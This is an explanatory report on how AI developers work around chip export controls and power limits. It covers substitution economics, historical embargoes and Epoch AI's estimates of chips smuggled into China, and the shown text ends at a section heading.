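# How AI developers get around limits on chips and power, and how long such limits hold

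## What a chokepoint is and why chips became one

Since 2022, governments have tried to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by restricting the advanced computer chips it runs on. The United States has gone furthest, requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips, and many of the machines for making them, to buyers in China. Some restricted developers buy smuggled chips or rent chips in another country, and others turn to domestic manufacturers or find methods that need fewer chips. Limits also arise without government action, most visibly where the electricity grid cannot supply a new data centre, and companies respond by building their own power plants or moving. A restriction may delay a developer by a month or by five years, depending on how effective these workarounds are.

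### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers train one by running a program that adjusts billions of numerical values, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Training takes data, methods (which the literature usually calls algorithms), people to devise the methods and run the process, chips to do the arithmetic, and electricity for the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for controlling chips. It treats electricity mostly as a way of spotting data centres, and hardly at all as a limit in its own right.

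Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that appears repeatedly in law, would occupy 20,000 A100s for six months, even if none of them ever idled. The same number of Nvidia's later H100s, which are roughly three times as fast, would need about two months. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power, so 30,000 A100s come to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, which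 also affect how useful a chip is for training.

At any moment, only some of these inputs hold a developer back. The binding constraint is the input that would speed up the work if the developer had more of it. A company with chips in a warehouse and no electricity to run them has a power constraint, and losing a few of those chips would not slow its work. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few suppliers that a government can restrict everyone downstream by controlling them. Restricting supply at a chokepoint delays a developer only if the restricted input is, or becomes, that developer's binding constraint. Chips were both a chokepoint and a binding constraint in early 2024, when, according to Sastry and colleagues, even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders.

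### Why chips suit control better than data or methods

Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Over the same period, the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, growing less than a hundredfold. Most of the remaining growth came from developers spending more and connecting chips into ever larger clusters. They kept spending because more compute produced better models. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, a pattern described by scaling laws. These laws are much less reliable for particular skills, which can appear abruptly.

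Compute also limits what a developer can do with a finished model. Most AI compute goes to inference, which means running trained models for users. Nvidia estimated the share at 80 to 90 per cent several years ago. A developer short of chips can presumably keep its training runs going for a while by serving fewer customers, so chip controls may hurt its business before they slow its research.

A government can use an input as a chokepoint only if it can control access to that input. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips, unlike the other inputs to AI, are detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain.

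Large-scale training can be detected because the facilities it needs are easy to notice. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the size of one that Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and needs a large building, permits and a grid connection. But a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing, and most large data centres house ordinary computing. A determined state could also hide a data centre underground at extra cost.

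Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. A chip can also do only a limited amount of work per second, so two users cannot both use its full capacity. By contrast, anyone can copy a published method for free; the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. But the power to cut off a user belongs to whoever holds the chip, and an exporting country has less control over that holder after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what export controls assume officials can do from then on. Officials must be able to check who is using a chip and for what, and to notice diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a buyer or country that needed a licence and did not get one. They must also be able to stop a restricted developer from renting equivalent compute or pooling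 weaker chips. The controls themselves supply none of these abilities, and most leaks happen because officials lack them.

Chips can be quantified in a way that talent cannot, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and connections. Measuring the compute used in a particular training run is harder in practice. Ansari points out that EU and US regulators have relied on developers' self-reported figures.

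Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the trained model that comes out at the end, as follows.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

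The ratings are the judgement of nineteen authors, most of them from AI governance institutes, universities and OpenAI, not measurements. They also apply to large amounts of compute. Running a single copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, which are easy to hide. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, controlling compute becomes much less effective at limiting who uses that model.

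### The supply chain

AI chips depend on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them; Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre graphics chips, the main type for AI, above 90 per cent. Other companies manufacture Nvidia's chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes these machines, and the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A top-end chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in the same package and feeds it data quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), some experts regard this memory as a key chokepoint for China's own AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own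 most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, and most developers rent from them.

Sastry and colleagues drew their market shares from sources dated 2020 to 2023, so the figures are a better guide to the structure of the supply chain than to today's exact shares. The chain is governable as much because a newcomer would need a long time to catch up as because any one firm has a large share. Entry costs are high, and existing suppliers cannot expand quickly. Some analysts think older lithography machines could replace EUV at a considerable loss of efficiency, so even the narrowest point in the chain may not be completely closed.

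### What governments have restricted so far

Washington began in 2018 by tightening controls on particular Chinese firms, Huawei above all, and moved in October 2022 to whole categories of technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules. The main steps to 2025, largely as the Congressional Research Service dates them, were these:

- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making such chips. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips.
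- October 2023: BIS redrew the line to take in a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which caught the A800 and H800. It also required licences worldwide for certain uses on behalf of companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Nvidia then designed the H20.
- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and put 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations on its Entity List, the register of foreign parties to whom sales need a licence.
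- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world. It exempted 18 partner countries, set limits on the computing power that most others could buy, and presumed refusal for China, Russia and North Korea. It also covered the weights of the most advanced models that developers keep private.
- April 2025: the government required a licence for the H20. In August BIS approved sales to China again, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.
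- May 2025: two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

A year after the announcement, the rule was still formally in effect, according to a legal decision by the audit office of Congress, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). BIS did not delete most of it until 19 November 2026. The rule that deleted it also restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

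The time between rules affects how long controls hold, even without smuggling. After the first rule, Nvidia had a year to sell chips designed to fall just under its limits, and after the second it had about seventeen months. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes a further loosening in January 2026, when the government stopped presuming it would refuse export licenses for some advanced chips and began reviewing applications case by case. A forecast that assumes the rules stay fixed will probably overstate their effect.

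Critics also worry that controls push China to build its own supply chain. The controls may have added urgency and customers to that project, but the Chinese government had already adopted the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the chain in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rule.

Governments also regulate training runs through compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required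 developers to report to the government above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

All three instruments attach duties to large training runs without capping their size. Heim and Koessler think this is the right use of compute. They defend it as an inexpensive first filter that a regulator can check before training begins, but warn against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. Better methods also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a less reliable indicator of capability.

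### Three aims

People who disagree about whether chip controls work are often judging them against different aims.

The official purpose of the US controls is to keep a lead over a rival state, so they can succeed even if Chinese models improve every year, provided the gap between American and Chinese capabilities remains. Better methods weaken the controls only a little if both sides get them. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that falling compute requirements matter less when the concern is relative capability, because the few developers with the most compute should keep the best models as long as more compute still produces more capability.

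That reasoning doesn't help anyone trying to keep a dangerous capability from small actors, such as a criminal group that wants help with a pathogen. If the absolute amount of compute a capability requires keeps falling, a small group can eventually afford it, however far ahead the leaders have moved. Some specialised models never needed much compute. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. Any control strict enough to cover a harmful model of that size would also cover a great many harmless ones.

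Slowing all AI developers, to give safety research or regulators more time, requires a restriction that binds the leaders. Export controls do not bind them and may even help them, since in a tight market chips that cannot go to China are available to other buyers. A 2025 amendment in the US Senate proposed to make that explicit by requiring exporters to certify that American buyers had first refusal. To control the overall pace, Heim and colleagues suggest a large government reserve of compute, which officials could use to vary how much is available to the economy. A legal cap on the size of training runs would be another option.

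Suppose a control sets a Chinese developer back by a year, and the developer then publishes its model's weights. The United States has kept its lead for that year, but small actors everywhere now have the model, and the frontier has moved on at the same speed as before. So there is no single answer to how long a control held. Delay has to be measured as how much later a given developer reaches a given capability because of the control.

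The delay a control causes is easiest to estimate in a fixed order. The first step is to judge how readily the developer can replace the restricted input with another input, source, method or place, because a control on something replaceable fails even with perfect enforcement. The second is to estimate how much leaks through smuggling, renting abroad, domestic production, better methods, training across several sites and, where power is the limit, private power plants and relocation. Comparing those amounts with what the developer needs gives the remaining delay. The choice of which controls to combine should come last, since closing the largest leak will usually add more delay than tightening a rule that already works.

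## Judging how replaceable an input is

A developer that loses half its chips may lose less than half its progress, because it can run smaller experiments, hire people to plan them better, or find chips elsewhere. These are all forms of substitution. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. Bus drivers and buses have an elasticity near 0, since a company with ten buses on the road gains nothing from an eleventh driver. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 replace each other readily.

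The elasticity of substitution describes how buyers respond to changes in relative prices. If compute becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to researchers' pay, a company with an elasticity of 2 will cut its compute per researcher by about 2 per cent, and a company with an elasticity of 0.5 will cut it by about 0.5 per cent.

### A worked example

Economists usually write this down as a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For AI research, it combines research compute, K, and labour, L, into the pace at which methods improve, Y:

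Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. When σ is 1, it becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas, and a 1 per cent loss of compute lowers output by about a × 1 per cent. When σ is 0, output depends only on the scarcer input.

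Set both inputs to 1 today, so that output is also 1, and give compute a weight of 0.45. Now suppose a control cuts compute to a quarter and leaves labour alone. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, so the 0.25 becomes 0.5. The weighted average is 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 = 0.775, and squaring that gives 0.60. The developer has lost 75 per cent of its compute and 40 per cent of its research output. The same arithmetic gives the output that remains at other elasticities and after deeper cuts:

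| Elasticity | Compute cut to a quarter | Cut to a tenth | Cut to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 48% | 35% |
| 1 | 54% | 35% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 20% | 2% |
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 1% |

The elasticity matters more as the cut deepens, and also when the developer tries to make up the loss with extra labour, which the table holds fixed. If the input is cut to a quarter of its old level, a developer needs about twice the labour to restore its old output at an elasticity of 2, and about three times at 1. At 0.7 it needs thirteen times the labour. At 0.5 no amount of labour is enough, because output cannot exceed 56 per cent of its old level.

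The formula becomes unreliable at the extremes. With an elasticity of 2, it predicts that a developer with no compute would keep 30 per cent of its output, even though testing a training method requires a computer.

Ryan Greenblatt estimated the weight of 0.45 by judgement in an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about how much one of Anthropic's models speeds up the company's staff. He prefers something close to Cobb-Douglas, trusts the figures only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, and calls weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. At an elasticity of 1, cutting the input to a quarter would leave 66 per cent of output with a weight of 0.3 and 38 per cent with a weight of 0.7. For a cut of that size, uncertainty about the weight therefore matters at least as much as moving the elasticity from 2 to 0.5.

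Karthik Tadepalli applied the same model in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (November 2026). He was responding to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI companies. METR found that research at Anthropic had sped up over the past year and attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute. When he counts that compute, AI's share falls below half, and he concludes that the case for rules limiting research compute gets stronger. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

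The weight applies only to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI agents and for training the final model as separate inputs, any of which could become a bottleneck. A chip control reduces all three at once, and the developer chooses how to divide the loss among them.

### Why the published estimates conflict

Most of the work on this elasticity comes from a debate about whether AI systems that improve AI could set off runaway progress without more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure it from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of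 compute. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58. When they measured compute in experiments close to the size of the company's largest training run, instead of in raw FLOP, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0.

Both results come from the same data. Raw compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought much more of it per employee, as they would if the two were easy to swap. But the largest models also grew so much that the price of an experiment close to their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them. The disagreement is about whether researchers need a lot of computation or tests at nearly full scale.

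The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the estimate near 0 badly wrong. The higher estimate is not very stable either. It drops to 1.49 if the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 if compute is priced another way. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and the original estimate is above it.

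Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used 0.7, a figure that economists had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson disputes the comparison with manufacturing and guesses that the figure for AI research is between about 0.83 and 1. He points out that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. He also doubts that near-frontier experiments are the real limit. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet methods kept improving.

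Part of this dispute matters little for judging a chip control, because both sides' estimates give similar results when compute is cut. If compute falls to a quarter and its weight stays at 0.45, Epoch's elasticity of 0.7 leaves 48 per cent of output, and Davidson's range leaves 51 to 54 per cent. The results are far apart only when labour grows a thousandfold, which is the case the two sides were arguing about. An elasticity near 0, however, would halve the remaining output and rule out any recovery through extra labour. A restricted developer also needs chips to run the AI agents that might supply that labour.

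Davidson notes that economists who measure over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because people need time to invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. If so, a control has most of its effect early, and estimates from its first year will overstate how long it holds.

### Giving up the least valuable uses first

The CES formula assumes that the elasticity stays constant however deep the cut. The economist Mancur Olson, who studied blockades and bombing in the 1960s, gave a good reason to doubt this. According to a commentary on the economics site VoxEU, he argued that cutting off an "essential" good so often achieved little because almost every good has both trivial and vital uses. In his words, it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". People who lose part of their supply give up the trivial uses first.

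Britain was his main case. Before the Second World War, it imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, fats, butter, cheese and sugar, and nearly two-thirds of its calories overall. By 1942, German submarines and a shortage of shipping had cut food imports to half their early-war rate, but calories per person stayed roughly constant. During the war, the government rationed foods such as meat and sugar but never bread or potatoes. Death rates among children and adult civilians were lower in 1942 than in 1939. British farms grew more, though not nearly enough to replace the lost imports.

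Olson found the same thing in German industry. In 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's ball bearings, and war production hardly changed. Many machines had been using ball bearings where plain bearings would do. Planners who assumed that each tank or aircraft needed a fixed quantity of bearings, an elasticity of 0, had greatly overestimated the target's importance.

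He did not think substitution always works. It works best in a rich economy, which has plenty of luxuries to give up, and when the attacker stops only part of the supply. Germany lost access to Romania's oilfields in August 1944 while Allied bombers were wrecking its synthetic fuel plants, and by December its army was planning an offensive that relied on capturing Allied fuel. So the elasticity is probably high for a small cut and falls as the cut reaches more valuable uses.

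AI developers have low-value uses of chips too. Besides serving fewer customers, they can drop their least promising experiments. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested testing ideas at smaller scale, stopping failed runs early and catching bugs before they waste a run, though some expected only small gains. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers and concluded that restricting compute may constrain some kinds of research more than others. A restriction that removes 20 per cent of a large developer's chips may therefore reduce its capability very little, but it would hurt more if the developer had already cut its waste.

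### How quickly power over supply fades

Olson's buyers changed how they used a good. A buyer can also switch suppliers, and the elasticity between rival suppliers measures how easily it can do so. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) base their account of economic power on this second elasticity in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their account, a dominant country's power over a buyer is the gap between what the buyer earns with full access to the country's goods and what it earns after losing them. They can estimate that gap before any loss of access, using the elasticity and the share of spending that goes to the dominant country.

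Even a small alternative supplier can greatly reduce the loss from being cut off by the main one. In a CES model, a buyer that keeps its spending constant retains (1 − share)^(1/(σ − 1)) of the input's services after losing its main supplier. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 3, the buyer retains 10 per cent if that supplier held 99 per cent of its purchases, 22 per cent if it held 95 per cent, and 39 per cent if it held 85 per cent. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an article in the IMF's magazine, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) say that an alternative with even a tenth of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. They cite Russia, which developed its own payment system and linked up with Chinese ones after Western governments imposed sanctions in 2014. They argue that this preparation helps explain why the much larger financial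 sanctions after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

Chips fit this account less well than payments do. The arithmetic assumes that the alternative supplier can expand at its old price. A payment system can take on new customers cheaply, but expanding chip production takes years and requires machines that may themselves be under export controls. China is also far from medium-sized, so a source that supplies a tenth of the world's chips would cover a much smaller share of its demand than of Malaysia's. The warning about reactions still applies, though. Clayton and colleagues used language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found Chinese firms responding to American chip controls with more research and development at home. These statements show what firms intended, but not how much came of it.

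### Four embargoes

When Germany went to war in 1914, it depended on Chile for most of the nitrate in its explosives and much of its fertiliser, and the British blockade cut off the supply. But in 1913 the chemical company BASF had opened a plant at Oppau that made ammonia using nitrogen from the air. In the autumn of 1914 the company committed to converting ammonia into nitrate, and by May 1915 it was doing so on an industrial scale. A much larger works at Leuna, built with state money, began production in April 1917. So Germany needed about eight months to get a working replacement and more than two years to get a large one. Much of the shortage fell on farmers, because the army took nitrogen that would have gone onto fields. Harvests fell, though the loss of farm workers and horses to the army probably did more harm than the blockade.

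The United States lost about 90 per cent of its natural rubber supply when Japan took Malaya and the Dutch East Indies in early 1942. Chemists already knew how to make a usable synthetic, which German companies had produced before the war. American output of synthetic rubber went from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. The government spent around $700 million on the plants. In the meantime it drew on a stockpile and cut drivers' use by rationing tyres from January 1942 and petrol nationwide from December, the latter largely to save tyres. Replacing natural rubber took about two years, and even then heavy-duty tyres still needed some of it.

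Both countries were copying products that were not improving. Nitrate made from air is the same chemical as nitrate dug up in Chile, and a tyre that was good enough in 1941 was good enough in 1944. Chips keep improving, so a country that takes five years to match today's best chip will still be behind. But chips are like nitrate and tyres in that a government that considers them vital will pay almost any price for them and let ordinary users go short.

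The Cold War controls are a closer match. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). In the late 1960s, the Soviet bloc decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers. The first copies entered production in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the originals and two years after it announced their successors. The bloc never closed the gap in computing, and it gave up much of its own design work in the attempt. CoCom explains only part of this, since Soviet planning was bad at turning inventions into reliable mass production regardless of the embargo.

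CoCom's best-known failure involved a machine that the Soviet Union could not make well enough itself. From 1982 to 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, shipped it large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the control systems. The sale was worth about $17 million, while American estimates put the cost of regaining the lost advantage in tracking submarines in the billions. The sale became public in 1987 and Congress punished both companies in 1988, but the Soviet Union kept the machines. It is still uncertain how much they mattered, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived.

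The Toshiba case closely resembles chip controls in that a few allied companies made the equipment and one government had to rely on others to enforce the rules. But a few milling machines were enough to shape propellers for a fleet and do lasting damage to the control, while a developer training large models needs tens of thousands of chips and has to keep buying new ones. A single illegal sale therefore does much less harm to a control on AI chips. The case is more worrying for controls on chipmaking equipment, since one machine can produce chips for years.

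After a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands in September 2010, Japanese traders reported that shipments of rare earths from China had stopped. China produced more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in magnets, glass polishing and electronics. Beijing denied imposing an embargo, and the disruption lasted about two months. China was already reducing its export quotas, and the prices of some rare earths rose about tenfold by mid-2011 before falling sharply.

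Japan budgeted about 100 billion yen for its response, and in 2011 a state agency and a trading house put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. Lynas's processing plant in Malaysia began production about two years later. Manufacturers also found ways to use less of the rare earths, and Japan's dependence on China for them fell from around 90 per cent to around 60 per cent over the following decade. Its dependence remained almost total for the heavier rare earths, and China was able to restrict exports again in 2025.

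Rare earths were hard to replace mainly because Chinese producers sold them so cheaply. Other countries had ore and knew how to process it, but new producers struggled to survive once prices fell. Molycorp, which had revived the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Chinese chipmakers face less of this pressure because American controls keep their strongest competitor out of much of the market. They struggle instead with know-how and equipment, which take much longer to develop with subsidies than a mine does.

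In the two quick cases, the country already had a method that worked at some scale before the supply stopped, and the product did not change while it built factories. The Soviet Union was copying products that kept improving, with weaker industry, and its lag lasted for decades. Japan had time and money, but it stopped reducing its dependence when what remained became tolerable. Chinese developers fall between these cases. They have domestic chips that work, which puts them ahead of where the Soviet computer industry began, but they are chasing a product that improves every year.

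## Counting smuggled chips

Smuggling gives restricted developers the chips that controls are meant to keep from them, so enough of it could cancel the controls without any new invention. Nobody records how many chips are smuggled, so every published total is an estimate based on the cases that prosecutors, journalists and researchers have happened to find.

The most detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. The estimate covers only chips physically moved into the country, not compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally lawful.

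Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, by following chips as they leave legitimate supply chains and by counting those that sellers trade inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. Because the values of the inputs are unknown, Epoch draws each one at random from a plausible range many times and reports the spread of the results.

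### Adding up the allegations

To count diverted chips, Epoch built a database of twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and press investigations and leaving out attempts known to have failed. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips, and the largest involves about 80,000 chips. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips. Many are B200s, a newer Nvidia chip that Epoch counts as roughly two and a half H100s, so the total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents. That is a quarter of the compute that China had imported legally or made itself.

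Two cases account for nine-tenths of the total, and the quantity smuggled is uncertain in both. In the larger case, American prosecutors allege that people associated with Supermicro, a Californian server maker, sold $2.5 billion of servers to a South-East Asian company that passed them on to China. The prosecutors trace only $510 million of the servers to China, but allege that most of the rest also went there.

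The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China or been in storage. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December that customers often leave servers in boxes for weeks or months, and that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to check.

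Epoch allows for this by using ranges for the diverted amounts, from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for Supermicro and from zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. It then reduces all its estimates by about a fifth to account for false or exaggerated reports.

### How the detection rate drives the answer

The last step is to scale up the count to include undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that indictments and press reports cover about 25 per cent of the diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The figure draws on estimated detection rates for other hidden offences, which are about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. Epoch thinks the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments.

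Dividing 282,000 by 25 per cent gives 1.1 million, about twice Epoch's median for this side, 530,000. The difference comes from the discounts. Working backwards from 530,000, Epoch in effect accepts about 130,000 H100-equivalents of the allegations as real. The same division at other detection rates gives these totals:

| Share of smuggling detected | Allegations discounted to 130,000 | Allegations at face value (282,000) |
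|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 260,000 | 560,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 350,000 |

The estimated number of smuggled chips roughly doubles if we believe every allegation instead of fewer than half of them. It changes eightfold across Epoch's range of detection rates, and nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

The error could go in either direction. Large schemes leave more paperwork and involve more people than small ones, so the share of chips detected could be well above the share of smugglers detected. But the Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and prosecutors did not charge anyone until March 2026. Smuggling that is still under secret investigation counts as undetected in Epoch's model, so some of the missing volume may surface even if policing does not improve.

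### Counting the sellers

The resale estimate doesn't need a detection rate because it starts with sellers inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and sellers advertise. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors that claimed to have them, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells, a method it took from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

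For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Middling values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each give a total of 120,000 chips. Some buyers import chips without a dealer, so Epoch assumes that dealers handle about 82 per cent of the trade, which raises the total to about 146,000. The least certain input is the number of chips per dealer, whose range spans a factor of sixty. One dealer told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while the *Financial Times* reported that a single company sold almost $400 million worth in about three months of 2025.

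Across both years, the resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averages the resale and diversion estimates, giving more weight to diversion, where indictments provide specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging random draws from two such distributions pushes the median up.

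Averaging also narrows the range, so the blended lower end of 290,000 is above the lower ends of both estimates, 180,000 and 230,000. That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but the estimates share several cases and much of the same press coverage. Someone judging the controls would do better to plan for a range of about 200,000 to 2 million. By Epoch's figures for legal imports and domestic production, that is roughly 15 to 60 per cent of China's compute.

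### How the estimates compare

CNAS estimated a median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from that figure and projected 2025. Epoch sets its own results beside theirs, with 90 per cent ranges:

| Quantity | Earlier estimate | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
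| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

The medians are closer in chips than in computing power because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved a larger share of newer chip models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of chips per seller, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

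In one separate check, CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces in December 2024 and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They describe this data as patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can claim stock they do not have.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only purchases and shipments it could find in documents. It found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Those shipments would contain about 540 chips if each chip sold for about $25,000, the price of an H100 in several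 of Epoch's cases. Together, the two sets amount to well under 1 per cent of the chips in Epoch's allegations.

This gap is not evidence against Epoch's estimate, because a search for chips named in customs paperwork cannot find shipments whose paperwork leaves the names out. C4ADS itself thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume. They do show, without relying on leaked records, that Chinese institutions were still buying restricted chips at the start of 2026.

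### Allegations and convictions

The main cases stood as follows in early December 2026:

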